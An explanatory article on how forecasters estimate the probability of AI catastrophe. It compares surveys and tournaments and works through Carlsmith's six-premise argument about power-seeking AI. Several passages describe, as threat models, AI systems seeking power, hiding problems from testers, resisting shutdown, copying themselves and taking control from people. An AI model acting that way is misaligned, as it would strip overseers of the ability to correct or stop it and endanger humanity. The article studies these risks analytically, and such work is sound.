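# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe under deep uncertainty

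## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of all humanity. AI systems might pursue goals their developers didn't intend and take control away from people, or people might use AI to build weapons deadlier than any that exist now. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no historical frequency to consult, and researchers who want to compare the danger with others state it as a probability. People informally use p(doom) to mean someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Published estimates range from far below 1% to above 90%.

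Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the future, and some arises because people use the same phrase for different events, dates and assumptions. Two people who quote 5% and 20% may therefore have the same expectations about the future.

### Credence and frequency

"Probability" can mean a frequency, which is found by counting. If 20 of 10,000 bridges of one design failed within fifty years, the frequency of failure is 0.2%, and anyone with the same records will get the same answer. "Probability" can also mean a credence, which is how strongly someone believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer who finds a crack in one of those bridges might give that bridge a 5% chance of failing. The bridge will either fail or not, and the 5% describes what the engineer knows about it. A colleague with better images of the crack could say 0.1% or 60% without either of them having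 miscounted.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 had both kinds of probability. According to the European Space Agency's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon?* (2025), an asteroid of its size strikes the Earth on average once every few thousand years. That frequency is of little help in predicting where this particular asteroid will be on 22 December 2032, so astronomers calculated its path from their observations. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimated chance of a collision with the Earth on that date fell from 3.1% on 18 February 2025 to 1.5% a day later, 0.28% after another night of observations, and finally 0.004%.

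The asteroid stayed on the same course while the estimated chance of impact changed. "The asteroid doesn't tell us where it is," the astronomer Tim Spahr told NPR (2025). Astronomers had a range of positions that fitted their observations, and the chance of impact was roughly the share of that range in which the asteroid hit the Earth. As further observations narrowed the range, the Earth's share grew for as long as the Earth stayed well inside it, so the estimate rose from about 1% to 3% before falling sharply.

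The estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon then rose gradually to about 4%, before the asteroid became too faint to observe. ESA pointed out that the estimate would stay the same until the asteroid could be observed again. Two observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 lowered it from 4.3% to zero, and NASA (2026) attributed the change to better precision, not a shift in the orbit. About 4% had been the right probability to assign for most of a year, even though the collision was never going to happen.

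A single miss cannot show whether the earlier 3.1% for the Earth was a mistake, because a 3.1% chance of a hit is also a 96.9% chance of a miss. The test for credences is calibration, which means agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, about 20% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% come true. Checking calibration takes many forecasts because it is a property of the whole set. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

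A probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), is only a credence, meaning a degree of belief. It can't be calculated from past cases, as a bridge failure rate can, because there is no record of how earlier civilisations fared after building machines more capable than themselves.

### World models, inside views and outside views

Astronomers could turn a few faint dots into a probability because they share the laws of motion. A forecaster of AI has to supply the equivalent, and it is usually a world model: an explicit account of how AI, institutions and events affect one another, from which a forecast follows. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set one out as a chain of six claims about the years up to 2070. In outline:

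1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outdo the best humans at tasks that confer it.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with very large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage).
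5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each claim a rough credence, which led to an estimate of about 5% that all of them were true. He called this estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10% because his judgement had changed.

This kind of reasoning takes the inside view, in which the forecast is based on the particular mechanisms of the case. In the outside view, the forecast is based on how similar cases have turned out. The forecaster chooses a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar, and uses the frequency of the outcome within it as a base rate. The choice is easy for the bridges, since other bridges of the same design are plainly similar, but for AI it can determine most of the answer. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together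 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger and had them study each other's reasons for eight weeks. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent. Both patterns have a real basis in history, but starting from one leads to a very different forecast than starting from the other.

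Neither group moved far towards the other. This is a fair example of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. The uncertainty about the asteroid was much milder. Astronomers did not know where it would be in 2032, but they agreed on how to work it out and on which observations would settle it.

### Which event, and by when?

People use "doom" to mean at least four different outcomes. Two of them are defined by how many people die or survive, so survivors could in principle check whether they had happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people debated and estimated the probabilities of various disasters. According to the researcher Rose Hadshar, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which today would be over 800 million people.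 It defined extinction as a human population below 5,000.

Permanent disempowerment is harder to check. People might survive it, perhaps in comfort, but they would permanently lose the power to decide what happens to the world. The widest of the four is the loss of humanity's long-term potential, a phrase from the philosopher Toby Ord that Carlsmith adopts as the definition of existential catastrophe. It covers extinction and any lasting condition in which people survive but can no longer achieve most of what they might have. A census could not confirm such a loss, and there is an argument that "permanent loss" has no computable definition.

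These outcomes overlap only partly. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, but humanity could recover and keep its long-term potential. AI systems could also take lasting control without killing anyone. Carlsmith treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims (5 and 6) because he does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. Complete extinction is one way of losing all long-term potential, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider extinction more likely than that loss.

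The tournament asked the same people about both of its outcomes and about three end dates. Some were experts on AI. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. These are the median answers that Hadshar gives for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
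| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The estimates depend heavily on the end date. The superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2100 is 3,800 times their probability of extinction by 2030. The choice of event also matters. For 2100, the experts' probability of catastrophe is four times their probability of extinction, and the superforecasters' is between five and six times theirs. A headline that set the experts' 12% against the superforecasters' 0.38% would therefore be comparing catastrophe with extinction. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is not directly comparable with either figure, because it concerns the loss of long-term potential and runs to 2120.

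Forecasters who disagree sharply about AI catastrophe may disagree much less when the event and the date are changed. By the end of a project run by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptical group gave a median probability of 0.12% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the worried group gave 20%. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, which included large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction, the groups gave medians of 30% and 40%. Because the period and the definition changed together, we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed to the convergence. But a sceptic in that study could answer "about one in a thousand" or "nearly one in three", depending on which harms and what period the question covered.

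### Conditional probability

Many published numbers carry an "if". A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The notation is P(A | B), which reads "the probability of A given B", and the useful rule is:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI safety, gives an example in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AI systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power, and asks how many people die. His guess is a 25% chance of literal extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of everyone alive. (That half is an average over very different outcomes. It is not a forecast that one person in two will die.)

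Suppose someone assigns a 20% probability to such a takeover and accepts Greenblatt's 25% probability of extinction given a takeover. Their probability of extinction by takeover is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Without changing any beliefs, they could report a p(doom) of 5% if "doom" means extinction or 20% if it means disempowerment.

The probability of extinction given an AI takeover is disputed. Greenblatt argues that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough. He thinks such a wish is about 85% likely. A reader who accepted the outline of this argument put the chance of the systems caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. Two people can therefore agree on the risk of a takeover and still disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

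The most common condition placed on these forecasts is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the organisers defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to transform the world as deeply. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median unconditional probability of extinction by AI before 2100 had been 0.225%. It rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, and to 3% when the end date was also moved to 2200. The experts' corresponding medians were 2%, 6% and 7%. The follow-up survey left "human extinction" undefined, so wording may explain a little of the difference. Most of it arises because the unconditional figure includes futures in which AGI does not arrive by 2070, which these forecasters thought much safer. A reader who mistakes the 1% for an unconditional forecast overstates the superforecasters'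 estimate more than fourfold.

### Changing a credence when evidence arrives

Conditional probabilities also determine how far a new observation should move a credence. The rule is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

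The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the claim that future AI systems will resist being shut down when it matters. A present-day system then resists shutdown in a laboratory test. The forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%.

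People can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and reach different probabilities, because they must choose the starting probability and the likelihood ratio themselves. Someone who began at 1% would reach only about 3% after the same test. Someone who began at 10% but thinks that such tests produce this behaviour equally often whether or not the claim is true would use a ratio of 1 and stay at 10%.

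Engineers can take a prior for bridge collapses from past records, which may also show how often a crack comes before a collapse. Astronomers can base their forecasts on measurement and physics. For AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to supply a prior or to show how often a worrying test result precedes disaster or a reassuring one precedes safety. Forecasters have to use judgement for both, so much of any estimate depends on how they treat what nobody knows. It is far from obvious whether that ignorance should raise or lower the estimate.

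## What probabilities do forecasters give, and why do they disagree?

Researchers have asked AI experts, superforecasters and the general public how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. This is partly because the researchers asked different people about different disasters. But a large gap remained even when one team asked the same question of people who had spent weeks studying each other's reasons.

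### Recent expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, now has a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe of the size used in the tournament, in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the experts' median probability of the catastrophe by 2100 was 2%. If progress is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median was 10%. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

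These are conditional probabilities, and the institute published no unconditional figure. Suppose a forecaster accepts both medians for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance. Their unconditional probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. A forecaster who accepts the same medians but gives rapid progress a 75% chance gets 8%.

The panel thinks a smaller disaster is more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of disaster, though in the 2022 tournament they were far less worried about extinction. They evidently think AI can do harm but doubt that the harm would ever reach humanity as a whole. Some panel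 members expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a larger one could happen.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 for three rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that nobody adds new protections against AI risks, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or developing weapons. That average fell to about 12% when the experts assumed that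 governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions.

Saeri and colleagues set a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" than the tournament did. A million deaths were enough, while the tournament required over 800 million. A financial loss above $100 billion also counted, even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same sum for its smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull upwards, while the institute reported medians.

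The 18 figures do not imply near-certain disaster, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated the risks are. With a 10% chance for each risk, for example, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, and 10% if they always occurred together. The experts did not estimate the combined probability, but Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated.

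### What AI researchers say

The research organisation AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon", so the figures people usually quote are from 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

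The researcher in the middle thought the outcome unlikely, but a sizeable minority thought it quite likely, which pulled the mean well above the median. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4% to bring the overall mean up to 16.2%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher believes, but a reader who trusted all the respondents equally and wanted one probability from them would take the mean.

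Both summaries leave out how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made up about half of the variation in forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty made up the rest. Those forecasts were about AI's progress and effects, not catastrophe, but there is no obvious reason to expect experts to be more certain about catastrophe.

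AI models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' estimates had ranged from 0% to 100%. This is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same text, including earlier human estimates, and their answers are therefore far from independent.

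### Two attempts to reach agreement

The 2022 tournament allows a cleaner comparison because superforecasters and experts answered identical questions. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and deliberation between June and October. The organisers offered incentives for accuracy and persuasive explanations, which gave participants a reason to share their best arguments. The superforecasters still finished with a median of 0.38% for extinction by AI before 2100 and the experts with 3%, and four months of discussion had not materially moved either group towards the other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

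Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction by nuclear weapons and by biological threats, but the difference was largest for AI. The two groups' forecasts of near-term progress were often close. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

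Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for concern. The institute had already brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an eight-week project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given extinction by AI a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10%.

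The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how advanced AI could transform the world, along with other material on existential risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Members of both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, and each of them had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed as follows:

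| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of even this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error.

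The medians also hide the variation within each group. By the end, the most worried sceptic gave a probability of 2%, and the least worried member of the other group gave 2.4%. The sceptics' highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of 20,000.

### How much do definitions explain?

The table below sets the main estimates side by side. They are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Who answered | Event | By | Probability | Reported by |
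|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI risk experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
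| AI experts, 2026, assuming slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | Kestin and Soares |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | Rosenberg and colleagues |

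Definitions account for much of the difference between the surveys, but not for the difference between the last two rows, where both groups used the same strict definition. Under that definition, only two outcomes counted: extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. If AI systems took all power but left billions of people living comfortably, that would not count.

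The two groups still disagreed widely when the definition of catastrophe was looser. The organisers also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The second figure is 32 times the first, whereas for existential catastrophe the ratio was about 170 (20% against 0.12%). In percentage points, however, the gap grew from 20 to 31. Many sceptics thought that killing every last person would be very hard, which partly explains their low figure for existential catastrophe but not why they also thought mass death so much less likely than the concerned participants did.

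### Who chooses to answer?

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed, so 0.12% and 20% do not show how common either view is. Kestin and Soares had less control over who took part in March 2026, when they put the 2023 survey's question to people attending a talk at Harvard University. Soares was speaking about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median among the 89 people who answered both before and after it was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend a talk on such a book are probably more worried than most. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes futures in which governments step in.

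Selection bias is harder to spot when all the respondents are experts. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves, and they warn that those who did may worry more than other experts. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own specialities, which they may have chosen because they found those risks alarming. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Field asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Industry professionals averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. Because this gap is so wide, the overall average depends heavily on how many people from each profession reply.

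### Do the sceptics lack information?

A different mix of respondents can change a survey's average, but that doesn't explain why a safety researcher and an engineer disagree. Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the expected tendency of intelligent systems to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated.

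The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry may also come first and lead people to read about safety. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and found no significant effect from any of them.

The Harvard talk did raise many newcomers' estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. But before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who did not, which is not what we would expect from Field's explanation.

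Unlike those two studies, the adversarial collaboration tested long exposure to the case for concern. The sceptics studied that case for weeks and could summarise it well by the end, but their estimates stayed close to 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply failed to understand each other, though they allow that some deeper understanding might take longer.

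Perhaps the groups understood each other but expected different things to happen soon. To find out, the organisers and participants drew up about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change someone's mind about 2100. For each of the 33 most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and what probability of catastrophe they would give if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

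The expected changes are small partly because of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore have at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 0.10 × 1% already makes up the whole 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also examined the cruxes one at a time, so several surprises together might change forecasts more. Still, they found little sign that the same questions would move both groups. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Questions about new lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways mattered more to the sceptics.

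### Speed of change and trust in long arguments

The groups largely agreed about how capable AI is likely to be by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

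Some sceptics explained the delay by arguing that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that many less common tasks would still require people. Their slower timetable helps explain why the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% and 40%, when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms. The concerned group placed most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

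It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the groups' different starting points, the slow pace of most historical change and the fate of large mammals after humans arrived. The evidence for that explanation is mainly what participants wrote about their own reasoning, and nobody measured its effect. There may also be a social element, since one highly informative crux for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely sensible, because if people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something important.

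The groups also differed in how far they trusted theory. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on an argument with several logical steps, even when no one had yet observed the danger it predicted. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting, and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. The sceptics also tended to describe extinction as requiring many things to go wrong in a short time: someone must build a vastly superior AI, it must turn against people, safeguards must fail, and it must then reach everyone. Some of the concerned participants instead described survival as requiring many things to go right.

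## How is a probability built from a model of the world?

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration described extinction as a series of steps that must all happen. Such a description becomes a forecast once someone gives each step a probability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide this work into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. They find that most published work on AI treats the two separately. For example, developers measure what their models can do, but a test score is only an input to a risk estimate. It leaves out who would use the ability, what they would use it against, and how that would lead to harm.

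Carlsmith's 2021 report does both for one scenario, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and many other people have redone it with their own numbers.

### Six premises and their product

The rule for the probability of two events extends to any number of them:

P(1 and 2 and 3 …) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

Each credence after the first therefore assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. These are Carlsmith's credences for the six premises, with the running product beside them:

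| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
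| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is a forecast of AI progress. Carlsmith did not argue for it in the report, but based it on expert opinion, his own judgement and research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and an understanding of the world seem necessary, or at least very helpful, for many jobs that people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do those jobs instead.

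The third premise is about how AI systems get their objectives. Developers search for a system that performs well on some measure of behaviour, but they neither choose nor fully understand the objectives it ends up with. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and train it against visible misbehaviour. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems, unless the system is hiding them. He was unsure how often that would happen, and settled on 40% for the premise.

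If the first three premises hold, some developers will be tempted to deploy dangerous systems, and the less cautious ones will put pressure on the rest. This is the main reason premise 4 gets 65%. The estimate isn't higher because smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to respond, and because companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Premise 5 gets only 40% because damage on that scale is still very far from the permanent loss of human control, and the world might yet recover. Carlsmith says he hadn't thought much about premise 6. He gives it 95%, leaving 5% for the possibility that a future run by AI systems turns out to be good.

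Multiplying the six credences gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith calls estimates made this way lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to, or a system that doesn't meet the first premise's definition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases, but nothing for people using obedient AI to do terrible things, since that is a different scenario.

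The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. When he entered low but defensible values for the premises, the product fell to about 1%, and with high values it rose to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### The same calculation in 2026

The first two premises concern whether people can build these systems and whether they will want to. There is much more evidence on both questions than there was in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long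 texts. By 2026 companies were also selling AI agents that plan and carry out long programming jobs with little supervision, which counts against the idea that narrow tools that cannot plan would meet most of the demand.

Neither fact fully establishes the first premise, which requires better-than-human performance at tasks such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. But the premise has until 2070 to come true, so a credence close to 1 is now reasonable. If we set it to exactly 1 and leave the other credences alone, we get:

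0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079, or about 8%

Setting the incentives premise to 1 as well gives:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 10%

A more cautious forecaster who gives each of the two premises 95% gets 8.9%.

Progress in AI can multiply the estimate by at most about 1.9 through the first two premises alone, because their combined probability was 0.52 and certainty about both would raise it to 1. Carlsmith's revision to more than 10% in May 2022 therefore cannot have come only from expecting faster progress or stronger incentives. He must also have raised at least one of the other four credences or his allowance for scenarios outside the argument. He did not publish new numbers for each premise.

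Most of the remaining uncertainty is about alignment, meaning whether developers can get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and about what happens if they fail. If premises 1 and 2 are certain, lowering the credence in premise 3 from 40% to 20% gives a total of 4.9%, and raising it to 60% gives 14.8%. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but researchers will have much less time if powerful systems arrive early, which is a reason to raise the credence. A reason to lower it is that researchers can now study capable systems directly, which they could not do in 2021. It is therefore a mistake to change the first credence to 1 and assume that the third must stay the same.

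### Where superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report and estimate the same six premises. In September 2022, 21 of them worked through it alone. They then compared and challenged one another's answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone had a last chance to revise in May 2023. The final medians were:

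| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave a higher probability than the original report that companies would build dangerous systems, but a much lower probability that people would let the damage grow out of control. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% in the report. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25%.

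The two sides differed most in proportion on premise 5, by a factor of eight, and most in percentage points on premise 6. The difference on premise 6 is partly about ethics, because two people can expect the same future under AI rule and disagree about how much value would be lost. The evidence of 2026 barely narrows the gap between the two sides, because setting the first two premises to 1 raises the superforecasters' product only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

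When asked for the overall probability directly, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their median answers on the individual premises. The two figures can differ because the person with the median answer on one premise is usually not the person with the median answer on the next. Individual answers also varied widely around the medians, ranging from 0% to 70% on premise 5 in the first round.

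### Replacing single numbers with ranges

A forecaster who writes 40% for a premise may feel that 15% or 70% would be almost as easy to defend. This range describes how far the credence could move if the forecaster learned more or thought for longer. To combine the ranges for six premises, modellers usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the six values and records the product. It repeats this several thousand times, and the spread of the products shows how widely the final answer varies.

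A small example can be worked out without a computer. Suppose that an argument has six premises, and that the forecaster thinks each one is equally likely to deserve a credence of 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose also that the premises are independent, so learning the right value for one says nothing about the others. The product then depends only on how many of the six deserve 0.9:

| Premises that deserve 0.9 | Chance of this | Resulting probability of catastrophe |
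|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.008% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |

The median is 0.07%, since the middle draw has three premises of each kind. The mean is 1.6%, more than twenty times as high. Nearly nine-tenths of the mean comes from the top two rows, which together have an 11% chance of occurring.

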